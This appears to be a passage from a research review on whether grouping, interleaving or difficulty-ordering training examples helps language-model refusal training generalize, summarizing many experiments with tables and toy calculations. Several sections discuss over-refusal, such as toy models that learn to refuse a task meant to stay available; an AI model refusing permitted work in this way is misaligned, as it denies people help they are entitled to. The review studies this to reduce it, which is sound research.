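The better order can also depend on what the learner is trying to do. Little and Nepangue (2025), in *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning...*, asked people to learn 16 nonsense words in four categories. Words for plants ended in "t", tools in "k", clothing in "b" and animals in "p". They told some participants to look for a rule and others to memorize the words, but didn't tell anyone the rule. Everyone saw each word six times, in either a blocked or an interleaved order.

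The test used the same words with the last letter changed. For example, "quitinoct" was a plant, and the test word was "quitinock". A person who had memorized the words would probably call "quitinock" a plant because it looks like "quitinoct", whereas a person who had found the rule would call it a tool. Little and Nepangue scored each participant according to the strategy they had asked that participant to use.

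Across two experiments with 459 participants, the rule-seekers gave the rule-based answer 53% of the time after blocked study and 29% after interleaved study. The memorizers gave the similarity-based answer 60% of the time after blocked study and 74% after interleaved study. In each experiment alone, only one of these two differences was statistically significant, but the direction was the same both times.

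In the second experiment, 228 of the participants returned about two days later. The pattern persisted. The rule-seekers did no worse than on the first day, while the memorizers had forgotten some of what they knew. Hughes and Thomas also list two experiments by Noh and colleagues that used categories defined by a verbal rule. Blocking led 55% to 46% in one and 44% to 38% in the other, but only the second difference was significant.

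The rule-seekers' scores varied so widely (a standard deviation of 43 points around a mean of 53%) that most must have been either very high or very low. Blocking probably helped more people find the rule, and those who missed it got little from either order. Interleaving led to better scores on the original words, 86% compared with 80%, regardless of the instructions. So blocked study slightly worsened people's memory of the training items, but it gave those looking for a rule a better chance of applying one to new items.

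That combination is attractive for refusal training, where learning a general rule matters more than remembering the training prompts. But the new words all belonged to categories the participants had already studied. A participant who had worked out that the last letter decides the category still could not have placed a word with an unfamiliar ending, such as "m". The experiment is therefore evidence about new wording within a familiar harm type, but it provides little evidence about a held-out one. It is also unclear which group of participants a language model resembles, because fine-tuning contains no instruction to look for rules and a network with billions of parameters has ample capacity to memorize.

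### Why similar examples give more consistent updates

The machine-learning argument for grouping harm types is based on gradient conflict. A training program averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and a fraud example would change them by (1, 2) while a malware example would change them by (1, −2). Each change has a length of about 2.24, but their average, (1, 0), has a length of 1. A batch of two such fraud examples would have moved the model by about 2.24.

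Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SDO*, express the loss in a formula. For a batch of $n$ examples with an average gradient $\hat g$,

$$\|\hat g\|^2 = \bar a - \frac{n-1}{2n}\,\Gamma,$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean squared length of the individual gradients and $\Gamma$ is the mean squared distance between pairs of them. In the example, $\bar a$ is 5 and $\Gamma$ is 16, so the squared length of the average is 5 − 4 = 1.

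Gao and colleagues also compare random batches with an ideal case in which every batch comes from a single cluster of similar examples. For batches of $n$ examples, the expected squared length of the average gradient is greater in the ideal case by $\frac{n-1}{n}\Phi$, where $\Phi$ measures how far apart the clusters' average gradients are. Grouping can therefore help most when these gradients differ widely, and it offers no benefit when they are the same. However, Gao and colleagues note that a longer step does not guarantee faster learning.

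The cancellation may even help transfer. In the two-parameter example, mixing fraud and malware cancels the changes on which they disagree and keeps the ones they have in common. If the first parameter controlled how the model responds to harmful intent and the second how it responds to talk of money, the mixed batch would make a smaller but more general change, affecting only the response to harmful intent, while the fraud batch would change both.

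Alternating pure batches would have much the same effect over two steps, because the malware batch would undo the fraud batch's change to the second parameter if the gradients had not shifted much in between. A long fraud block has no malware batches to undo that change, so evidence that batches of similar examples help does not support using long blocks.

### Training on batches of similar examples

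SDO fills batches with similar examples. A separate text encoder first turns every prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The program then goes through the data set, taking each example with its four nearest neighbours, and cuts the resulting stream into batches. In the mathematics experiment, the batches held eight examples, so each contained parts of at least two neighbourhoods. After every epoch, the program reduces the chance of drawing examples it has already used often.

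Gao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The figures are means of three runs.

| Training | Measure | Shuffled | SDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on school mathematics | Accuracy after 3,000 steps | 76.24% | 78.09% |
| | Final accuracy | 82.41% | 82.89% |
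| DPO on preference pairs | Final margin between chosen and rejected answers | 0.314 | 0.358 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Loss after 200 steps (lower is better) | 1.526 | 1.503 |
| | Final loss | 1.095 | 1.096 |

The main benefit was faster learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned slightly faster at first but reached the same final performance. The gain from DPO lasted to the end of the run. All the tests used the same kind of material as the training, so none measured transfer to an unfamiliar type of task.

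The gradients did become more consistent under SDO. Gao and colleagues recorded them in the model's last trainable layer during the first 3,000 steps of mathematics training. The mean coherence between pairs of gradients, which is higher when they point in more similar directions, was 0.29 with SDO and 0.17 with shuffling. Gao and colleagues call these measurements supportive evidence, and the link between coherent gradients and better accuracy remains a correlation.

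Gao and colleagues ran each variant of SDO only once, and several did worse than shuffling for part of the run. After 3,000 steps, shuffling had reached 77.18%, while SDO had reached 79.68% with four neighbours per example, 75.28% with two and 76.95% with eight. With eight neighbours, a batch of eight could come almost entirely from one neighbourhood, so the purest batches were not the best. A version that worked out the neighbourhoods once and never updated them had reached 74.68%, although it overtook shuffling by the end. Harm categories are also fixed groups, but the comparison is rough because the fixed neighbourhoods suffered from changes that SDO itself made to the pool of examples.

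When Gao and colleagues removed the rule that limits repeated use, average accuracy on the validation questions rose from 82.34% to 83.78%, but accuracy on the weakest fifth of question types fell to 53.04%, from 55.94% with shuffling. The model had trained too much on the most crowded neighbourhoods. In refusal training, a higher average would not justify a similar drop, since attackers can look for the harm types a model handles worst.

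EP-Order, another 2026 method, comes closer to true blocks. It trains a preliminary model on a small part of the data, such as 10%, uses that model to sort all the examples into clusters, and then presents the clusters one after another, with similar clusters next to each other (*Group-wise Data Ordering*, 2026). Between clusters, it inserts mixed regions of examples from the previous, current and next cluster to soften the sudden change in gradients and limit forgetting. Across 14 benchmarks, covering text, images and models that can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, EP-Order brought broadly consistent improvements over random shuffling.

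This is the best evidence that a language model can benefit from long stretches of similar material. But the blocks had a good deal of mixing built in, and the clusters separated material as different as image questions, mathematics problems and open-ended writing. When Yang and colleagues used plain blocks of closely related medical topics, with no mixed regions, accuracy was within a tenth of a point of the accuracy with shuffling. Nearly all of their blocked batches came from a single topic, so consistent gradients alone did not help there.

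### Two tasks in separate circuits

The experiment that most directly connects training order with refusal used very small models that were not trained on language. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of five symbols. Each sequence contained four strings with their answers and a fifth without one. In some sequences the answer was always the string's first symbol, and in others always its last, so the model had to infer the rule from the four examples. The two tasks conflict because the answer for a string such as "jaegm" is "j" under one rule and "m" under the other.

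Some models trained on an even mixture of the two tasks throughout, while others began with 90% of one task and 10% of the other and moved gradually to 50:50. All 100 models with the uneven start learned to do both tasks on new sequences with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 22 of the 100 with the even mixture. The other 78 kept guessing between the first and last symbol on new sequences while their training loss continued to fall, which suggests that they were memorizing. When every epoch used fresh sequences, leaving no fixed set to memorize, the uneven start succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and the even mixture in none.

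Bruijns and colleagues then taught the models to refuse one of the two tasks by replacing its answers with a special refusal symbol. They kept the correct answers for the other task, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. To keep the comparison fair, they used only models that had learned both tasks. Models with the uneven start refused the intended task and seldom refused the other. Models with the even mixture began to refuse the other task too, and recovered only as fine-tuning went on.

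The explanation seems to be how the models had organized the two tasks. The researchers disabled the second layer's attention block, which combines information from different positions in the sequence, by replacing its output with an average. In models with the uneven start, accuracy on the first-symbol task fell to 2%, while accuracy on the last-symbol task stayed at 99%. In models with the even mixture, accuracy fell on both tasks, to 43% and 52%. The models with the uneven start had largely separate circuits for the two tasks, while those with the even mixture used a shared circuit. Refusal training then used the components that already performed the tasks, so it affected both tasks when they shared a circuit.

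Across many settings, models with more specialized components showed less over-refusal. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer models but only −0.21 in four-layer ones, so the link may weaken further in larger networks. Bruijns and colleagues mention a parallel in work by Flesch and colleagues, where people formed more separate representations of tasks when they practised them in blocks.

A second experiment used an invented language of short personal profiles with five rules, for example that anyone called Alice must be a builder. Some training profiles broke the rules. Their share either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total in both cases. All the models then trained on rule-abiding profiles only. Afterwards, both groups followed the rules almost perfectly when they wrote freely, but on prompts designed to trigger a rule, the models that had started with mostly rule-abiding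 data broke it less often. Lowering the share from 80% to 5% worked as badly as keeping it at 80%. For this task, the benefit came from having the good examples early, and separating the two kinds of data in time was not enough.

These results give only limited support for grouping harm types. The uneven schedule never separated the tasks into blocks, since the rarer task always made up at least 10% of the data and the run ended with an even mixture. The schedule also changed the tasks' overall shares of the data, with the early task supplying about two thirds of all examples in the published version. A constant 85:15 mixture, which has no order, had similar effects in all five runs of each version. Bruijns and colleagues think that any imbalance leads the model to learn the more common task first, and that this keeps the circuits separate.

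Also, the order they varied was that of pretraining, when the model first acquired the two abilities. Before refusal training starts, a language model has already learned about fraud and malware from ordinary text on mixed subjects. Sorting a few thousand refusals by category would come too late to determine how the model represents those subjects, though it might still affect which parts of the model the refusals act on.

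Most importantly, the experiment counted refusal that spread from one task to the other as a failure, because the second task was meant to stay available. With a held-out harm type, that spread is the goal. If grouping did put fraud and malware into separate circuits, refusal learned from them might be less likely to extend to a request about poaching. The result is more encouraging for over-refusal, where the goal is to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To do that, an engineer would change the order of harmful and harmless material, and could leave the harm types mixed.

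### What a block of fraud requests might teach

No experiment has tested these arguments on refusal data, so applying them to harm types is inference. At best, training on a run of varied fraud requests would teach a model what phishing, forged invoices and romance scams have in common, which should help it refuse a new kind of scam. It might also help with a held-out category that involves deception, such as election disinformation.

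A block could just as well teach a model to refuse based on topic, which is the assumption behind the case for mixing. In *The sequence of study changes what is encoded during category learning*, Carvalho and Goldstone report that people were sensitive to features that were frequent in a category but did not define it after blocked study, but did not seem to be after interleaved study. Words such as "bank", "account" and "payment" are features of this kind, and a model that relied on them might refuse to explain how to dispute a bank charge.

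If a block contains only harmful requests, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Students in Carvalho and Goldstone's blocked condition had a similar shortcut, since they could get 75% of the practice trials right by repeating the previous answer. Harmless requests on the same topic would make both shortcuts less successful, so a fraud block would need questions about reporting scams and reading bank statements as well as requests to commit fraud.

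Adding them would also bring back some of the gradient conflict that grouping is supposed to remove. SDO measures similarity by the prompt alone, so it would tend to put a request to write ransomware in the same batch as a question about how ransomware spreads. The model should refuse the first and answer the second helpfully, so their gradients probably conflict sharply. The model learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones through this conflict.

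There may be little conflict between harm types for grouping to remove. *Before Retrieval Begins* rotates the same few refusals through all its harmful requests, so requests of different types train the model to produce nearly the same words. Grouping would help more where the safe answers vary by harm type.

The attention account also leaves open what should count as the category. A model can refuse harmful requests without naming the type of harm, so the category might be "harmful request" itself, whose members vary enormously. Showing a fraud request next to a malware request and a harassment request would then bring out what they share. In that case, Carvalho and Goldstone's reasoning supports grouping by harm type to teach the model what fraud is, but mixing the types to teach it what harm is in general. Refusing requests from a held-out harm type depends on learning the general concept.

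## The case that category order matters little

A third view is that the order of the examples usually has no lasting effect on the model, whereas the arguments for mixing and for grouping both depend on such an effect. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the parameters, and if the changes are small enough, the same examples produce nearly the same total change in any order. The main exception is when some examples pull the model towards one answer and others towards a different one. Refusal examples mostly pull the same way, so on this view sorting them by harm type should change little.

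### Why small steps end near the same place

If each batch had a fixed gradient, plain gradient descent would reach the same final parameters in any batch order, because it subtracts the sum of the steps from the starting parameters. Real gradients change as the parameters move, but a small step changes the next gradient only slightly.

Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0. Category A pulls it towards 0 and category B pulls it towards 1. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and the model trains for 20 steps on each category.

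| Order | A pulls to 0, B pulls to 1 | Both pull to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All A, then all B | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| All B, then all A | 0.11 | 0.985 |
| Alternating, ending on B | 0.52 | 0.985 |
| Alternating, ending on A | 0.47 | 0.985 |

In the first row, the A steps do nothing because the parameter is already at 0. The 20 B steps then leave 0.9²⁰ of the distance to 1, or about 0.12. Alternation keeps the parameter near the midpoint. When both categories pull towards 1, every step cuts the remaining distance by 10%, so all four orders leave 0.9⁴⁰ of it, or about 0.015. Order matters in this example only when the categories pull towards different values.

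Smaller steps reduce the effect of order when the categories alternate, but not when each is trained in a single block. With a tenth of the step size and ten times as many steps, alternation ends at 0.49 whichever category comes last, while A then B still ends at 0.87. A long block of B moves the parameter most of the way to B's target even when each step is small. The averaging argument therefore holds for categories with different targets only if training returns to each category before the parameters have moved far.

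*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) gives a general formula for one step on each of two data sets:

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at the start, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. In the example with opposite pulls, both Hessians are 1, $g_A$ is 0 and $g_B$ is −1, so the formula gives 0.1² = 0.01. Calculating the steps directly gives the same difference, since an A step followed by a B step ends at 0.10 and the reverse order ends at 0.09. When both categories pull towards 1, the two terms cancel.

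On real models, the measured difference was between 99% and 100% of the predicted one for learning rates up to 0.01. But the formula covers only one small step on each data set, and real training blocks can last hundreds of steps. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* uses the same quantity to predict which of two training orders will work better. According to Chen and colleagues, its accuracy in instruction tuning fell from 98% with one step per domain to 73% with 20. Chen tried a related score on six pairs of mathematics skills, with blocks of 162 to 324 steps, and it tended to predict larger order effects for the pairs where they were smaller. Six pairs is a small sample, but the one-step theory can't reliably predict the effects of long blocks.

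If the difference were zero everywhere, the result of training would depend only on how much data came from each domain. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) describes this as an ideal case that real domains are unlikely to meet because of catastrophic forgetting.

### Optimizers with a memory

Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, an optimizer that updates parameters using a running average of recent gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this average makes example order matter more than it does in plain gradient descent.

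In plain gradient descent, swapping two batches changes the result in proportion to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the effect to a quarter. This is because the first step moves the parameters in proportion to the learning rate, which changes the next gradient in the same proportion, and the second step multiplies that change by the learning rate again.

A running average of gradients makes order matter in a second, more direct way. With a typical setting, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current gradient. A gradient therefore contributes 0.1 of its weight to the current step, 0.09 to the next, 0.081 to the one after, and so on. After 16 steps, the first gradient has contributed 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.815, of its full weight, while the last has contributed only 0.1. Swapping the two changes the total even if the parameters have hardly moved and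 the gradients are the same as at the start. This change is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate only halves it.

Sweeney tested the explanation on Pythia-1B, a small language model. The order effect was proportional to the learning rate raised to the power 1.99 under plain gradient descent, and to the power 1.00 with a running average added. In a third version, the average covered more steps at lower learning rates, so that it always spanned the same amount of training progress. The power rose back to 1.96, which is good evidence that the optimizer's memory causes the difference.

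The order in which examples are shuffled can affect results enough to make a close comparison unreliable. Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on an even mixture of mathematics and code and on a 70:30 mixture, with 25 random shuffles of each. The mixtures differed by less than 0.002 in average loss on held-out text. Comparing one run of each would have ranked them incorrectly between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the learning rate. This noise is one reason a direct test of category order would need many runs.

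Sweeney's result is weaker evidence that sorting by category has a lasting effect, because it applies to a short window of training, and independent reshuffling can average the effect out across windows. The running average also depends mostly on recent gradients. If the gradients stayed fixed over a 300-step run, every gradient except the last 21 would contribute at least 90% of its full weight. The last few batches of a blocked run would lose the most weight, but a decaying learning rate already makes their steps tiny.

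### Ten arrangements of two conventions

Chen's experiment on conflicting mathematics conventions tests the averaging argument at a more realistic scale. The main data set had two halves, each with 864 different competition problems. The answers were correct in one half and one too high in the other. The prompts did not indicate which convention applied, so training on both halves could not teach a model which one to use on a new problem.

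Chen trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten arrangements of these data for 324 steps, with 16 problems per step. Each arrangement had three runs with a decaying learning rate and three with a constant one. The model then answered 200 new problems four times each, and Chen scored the answers under both conventions. The table shows the percentage of answers correct under either convention that were correct under the plus-one convention.

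| Arrangement | Decaying rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed within each batch | 41.3% | 36.3% |
| Switch every step | 44.9% | 42.5% |
| Switch every 3 steps | 41.3% | 45.1% |
| Switch every 6 steps | 43.6% | 45.9% |
| Switch every 9 steps | 41.4% | 45.0% |
| Switch every 18 steps | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| Switch every 27 steps | 40.7% | 56.5% |
| One convention per batch, batches in random order | 42.5% | 58.5% |
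| Switch every 54 steps | 49.2% | 81.6% |
| Fully blocked, plus-one convention last | 86.9% | 85.0% |

With a decaying learning rate, Chen's criterion for telling two results apart separated full blocking from the other nine arrangements, which formed a single group. Without the two most blocked arrangements, the spread was 4.2 percentage points with a decaying rate and 22.2 with a constant one. Full blocking differed greatly from the mixed arrangements under both schedules.

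With three runs per arrangement, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so arrangements described as indistinguishable may still differ by a smaller amount.

The result of full blocking depended largely on which block came last. When Chen reversed the two blocks, the plus-one convention's share fell from 87% to about 3%. Yet the total number of problems the model could solve under either convention stayed roughly constant, varying by less than 10% across the main arrangements. Of the problems the model solved both after mixing and after blocking, it switched conventions on 48%.

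A control experiment supports the idea that order matters because of disagreement. Chen compared full blocking with mixed batches when both halves used the same convention. Accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, versus 23 points when the halves used conflicting conventions.

With a decaying learning rate, using one convention per batch changed the balance between conventions by only about one point compared with mixed batches. The difference was larger with a constant learning rate, where random order can leave several batches of one convention close together at the end of training. These results are relevant to the claim that batches of similar examples teach a model better by giving more consistent updates.

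### How the learning rate can hide the order

A decaying learning rate weakens order effects because late steps are too small to move the model far, and later training dilutes the effect of early steps. In the one-parameter example, which shows this well, suppose A and B again pull the parameter towards 0 and 1, and training alternates between five steps of A and five steps of B until each has had 20.

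| Learning rate | Ending on A | Ending on B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Falling steadily from 0.2 to 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The average learning rate is nearly the same in both rows. With the falling rate, the early blocks swing the parameter widely, but the swings shrink and the parameter settles near the middle. With the constant rate, the last block still takes full-sized steps, and there is no later block to offset them.

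Chen proves a general limit on the effect of alternating between two sources. To a first approximation, the effect is at most proportional to the time a full cycle takes multiplied by the greatest influence that any single moment of training has on the final parameters. The limit rises with longer blocks, which lengthen the cycle, and with a constant learning rate, which increases that maximum influence. The limit explains the direction of Chen's results but doesn't predict their size.

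Full blocking is harder to interpret because Chen's blocked runs restarted the decaying learning-rate schedule for each convention, so the second convention got full-sized steps again. In the one-parameter example with 20 steps of A and then 20 of B, restarting the schedule for B gives 0.90, close to the 0.88 from a constant rate. A single schedule that decays across both blocks gives only 0.66. An engineer who sorts a refusal file by category and changes nothing else would normally use a single schedule, so they might see a weaker effect than Chen did.

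Chen tried full blocking with a single schedule but set the comparison aside because the model solved fewer problems overall (44% against 51%). Chen also tested restarting the schedule halfway through a run with blocks of 27 steps, keeping the data order the same. The plus-one convention's share fell from 41% to 29%, a larger change than the one produced by varying the block length from 1 to 54 steps under a single decaying schedule. Because full blocking had favored that convention, Chen concludes that the restart did not cause the blocked result. However, neither convention had a schedule to itself in this test, so it does not show how a single schedule would affect a fully blocked run.

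Independent work on pretraining also supports the role of the learning-rate schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. Models trained at a constant learning rate had strongly overfitted to the end of the data, while those whose rate fell linearly to zero had not.

Chen's main result only partly replicated on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Chen had set a limit in advance on how far the less blocked arrangements could differ under a decaying rate, and their spread of 5.4 points exceeded it. The original model's spread of 4.2 points also exceeded the limit, so Chen had chosen a poor test. After seeing this failure, Chen applied a different measure to the second model, and the results matched the original's, with nine arrangements between 42% and 48% and full blocking at 89%.

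When training alternated between conventions in 54-step blocks, reversing which convention came last shifted the first model's accuracy by about 8.5 points towards the new last one. Qwen3-8B showed no such shift, perhaps because blocks of that length had little effect on it. Chen ran the constant-rate comparison only on Qwen2.5-7B, so the fivefold difference comes from one model and one artificial conflict.

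### Evidence from less artificial data

Chen and colleagues' larger study of mathematics training found little benefit from rearranging data that did not conflict. Within one domain, changing the order, the degree of mixing or the combination of skills shifted accuracy by an average of 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points, while noise alone could produce a shift of about 1.9. The largest order effect was 6.2 points, but two repeats of the experiment gave 1.0 and −1.5 points.

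When order does matter, which order is better can depend on how long training lasts. In Chen's tests of six pairs of mathematics skills, the order that appeared better reversed for four pairs when training went from one epoch to three. For algebra and combinatorics, one order went from a 7.8-point advantage to a 6.2-point disadvantage. A rule such as "put fraud before malware" might therefore fail if training ran for more epochs.

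Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy over Discrepancy*, tested the order of training stages on LLaMA2-7B with two question-answering data sets and two summarization data sets. They started with question answering, started with summarization, or alternated between the two every epoch.

| Order | Question answering (F1) | Summarization (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering first | 70.5 | 40.9 |
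| Summarization first | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Alternating by epoch | 70.3 | 40.7 |

F1 and ROUGE-L measure overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The 0.2-point range is weaker support than it looks for the view that order hardly matters, because the method made order effects less likely. Each stage trained its own adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, so a later stage could not overwrite what an earlier one learned. Ye and colleagues give this as the reason for the stable scores. In ordinary refusal training, fraud and malware examples update the same parameters. A held-out harm type would also have no adapters of its own, so the experiment is a poor guide to transfer.

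Dividing the four data sets between the two stages at random lowered the scores to 68.1 and 39.0, so how the data sets were grouped mattered more than the order of the stages.

The choice of training data can have an even larger effect. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, trained models on several types of question generated from the same collection of neuroscience papers, including definitions, multiple choice and critiques of methods. Each run used 6,000 examples split equally among the chosen types, which never included the type used for testing.

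Choosing the right question types raised accuracy by up to 14 points on a type absent from training, compared with using all the available types equally. Replacing an average type with critiques lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points on questions that require combining several facts. Both effects are larger than the 6.2-point order effect that Chen and colleagues could not reproduce, though the models and tasks were different. However, multiple-choice answers and critiques have very different forms, so these tasks probably conflict more than refusals of fraud and malware do.

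### What follows if refusals agree

If the training data pair every harm type with nearly the same refusals, training resembles the version of the one-parameter example in which both categories move the parameter towards 1. Blocked, interleaved and shuffled runs should then have similar harmful response rates on a held-out category. A decaying learning rate or shorter blocks should shrink any difference.

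The right responses to harmful and harmless requests differ much more than the right responses to fraud and malware requests. If the averaging argument is right, separating harmful from harmless requests into long blocks should therefore do far more damage than separating fraud from malware. The proportions of harmful and harmless requests probably matter too. In another of Chen's experiments, which mixed numerals with spelled-out numbers, changing the mixture from 1:1 to 2:1 lowered the rarer convention's share from 45% to 31%.

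Where harm types call for different forms of safe answer, order would probably affect the style of the answer more than its safety. Even that effect may be small, because the request usually shows which style applies. When Chen added a marker to each prompt to identify the convention, the difference between blocked and mixed training fell from 9.9 points to 0.1. However, a request from a held-out category would have no such established cue. The topic of a request may also not work as well as an explicit marker, and a follow-up experiment that tied the convention to a feature of the problem text gave no usable result.

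Order may still matter even when every category calls for refusal. The one-parameter example has only one way to move towards refusal, but a real model's refusals can depend on different features of a request. Suppose a simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It should score every harmful request at 1. A fraud request has the value 1 for harmful intent and 2 for topic, while a malware request has 1 and −2. The weights start at zero.

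Every training example has a target score of 1. If the model trains on fraud and malware together until it fits both, its weights become 1 for intent and 0 for topic, and it also gives the correct score of 1 to a held-out request that has harmful intent but neither topic. If it fits fraud first and then malware, the weights become 0.52 and −0.24. It then scores malware at 1, but its score for fraud falls from 1 to 0.04, and the held-out request scores 0.52, about half its score under mixed training.

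Other features can give the opposite result. If fraud and malware each have their own topic feature with a value of 1, the held-out request scores 0.67 after mixed training and 0.75 after blocked training. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for simple linear models that fit each block completely. If the targets are consistent, blocking and mixing give the same answers on the training examples of the last block. They can differ on other examples unless every input in one block is orthogonal (at right angles) to every input in the other. In that case, training on one block doesn't change the scores for the other.

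These calculations exaggerate the likely effect in refusal training, because short runs with small steps don't fit each block completely before the next one starts. They also show a gap in Chen's same-convention control, which used two random samples of the same kinds of problem. Fraud and malware requests differ in subject even when the correct response is identical. How much order matters for such data depends on how much refusals of different harm types rely on the same features inside the model.

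## The case for ordering by difficulty instead

The fourth view is that engineers should order requests by difficulty rather than harm type, starting with those the model almost refuses already and ending with those it is most willing to answer. For example, a model may already tend to refuse a crude request to empty a stranger's bank account, yet readily write an appeal for a charity that doesn't exist. Both requests involve fraud, but the second needs more training. Machine-learning researchers call an order from easy to hard a curriculum, and the reverse an anti-curriculum.

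This view has the most direct evidence of the four, because Kumar and colleagues tested it on safety data. But most of the improvement they found came from changes other than a simple easy-to-hard order.

### Curricula for image classifiers

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced curriculum learning in 2009, reporting that networks learned faster when examples ran from easy to hard than when they came in random order. The usual method uses a scoring function to rate each example's difficulty and a pacing function to set how much of the sorted data is available at each point in training. Training starts with the easiest examples and adds harder ones, but continues to use the easy ones.

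Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall's *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) took its difficulty scores from a network trained on different data. Switching from a small set of easy images to a larger set in a single step improved accuracy about as much as expanding the set gradually. Most of the benefit therefore seemed to come at the start of training.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* to find out when the order of training examples helps. They scored each image by how reliably networks classified it correctly when it was left out of their training data. They combined 180 pacing functions, which set how the pool of training images grows, with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The random order grew the pool in the same way but added images regardless of difficulty, which separates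 the effect of difficulty from the effect of a growing pool.

In runs of normal length, about 100 passes through the data, many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but no order was significantly better than ordinary training after a correction for luck. The best of 180 pacing functions will usually beat the average ordinary run even if pacing does nothing, so Wu and colleagues trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the standard.

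When training was short, at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) or 352 steps (about one), starting with easy images beat ordinary training, but starting with hard images did not. At 352 steps, the random order with a growing pool of images also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from concentrating on a small set of images.

Easy-first order also helped when many labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled the labels of 20% to 80% of the images, and easy-first order did best by a wide margin at every level. But the best pacing functions at 20% and 60% left out all the mislabelled images, so the benefit at those levels came from selecting data.

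Refusal training often lasts only one to five passes, and its labels can be unreliable, so both conditions might apply. However, fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of the abilities it needs, so five passes may not be "short" in the same sense.

### Mixed results on language models

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They trained six models on synthetic reasoning problems and tested whether the models generalized to harder ones. In one set, the training problems took one to five arithmetic steps and the harder test problems took six to eighteen. The researchers compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each.

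None of these schedules was reliably better than random order, in either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, Llama 3.2 3B solved 44% of the problems with 11 or more steps before reinforcement learning and 87% afterward, whether the training order was random or easy to hard. The harder problems followed the same rules as the training problems, so they tested greater difficulty within a familiar category. Mordig and colleagues add that a curriculum might still affect how fast a model learns.

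Other experiments have found effects, but not always in the same direction. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the models' accuracy when they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps.

| Model | Test problems | Shuffled | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | School | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
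| | Competition | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | School | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| | Competition | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| | Competition | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

Hard-first order was best on the school problems for all three models. On the competition problems, easy-first order was best for two models and shuffling was best for the third. Each test had 512 problems, so chance could move a score by a few points, but it is less likely to explain the 8.4-point gain for Llama.

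The better direction also depended on the definition of difficulty. When difficulty meant the number of steps, Llama scored about ten points higher on the school problems with the hard-first order. When Jia and colleagues defined difficulty by how low a probability the model assigned to its own answers, the easy-first order did better, by 65.4% to 60.2%. Advice to sort by difficulty therefore needs to specify the measure, since two reasonable measures can favor opposite orders.

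Some of the better results come from using a curriculum first and then ordinary shuffling. In *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and code for two passes. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, compared with shuffling both passes.

| Model | Easy first, then shuffled | Hard first, then shuffled | Easy first in both passes |
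|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | −0.5 | −8.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +4.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.6 | −0.6 | −6.5 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to part of the data when both passes ran from easy to hard. A strict difficulty order has the same weakness as a long block of one harm type, because in both cases training ends on one kind of material.

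Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, observed the resulting forgetting directly. They sorted pretraining data by existing data-selection scores, such as ratings of quality or difficulty. A small model's predictions on the lowest-scoring tenth of the data improved rapidly at first, then worsened in the second half of training.

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to go through the range of scores several times. With nine examples numbered by score and three cycles, the order becomes 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6, 9. Their preferred method combines a general rise in score with some revisiting, gradual transitions and local shuffling. In fine-tuning on code, average accuracy was 55.4% with random order, 58.3% with strict sorting and 60.5% with this method. But they report the best of several settings for their method, which makes chance gains more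 likely.

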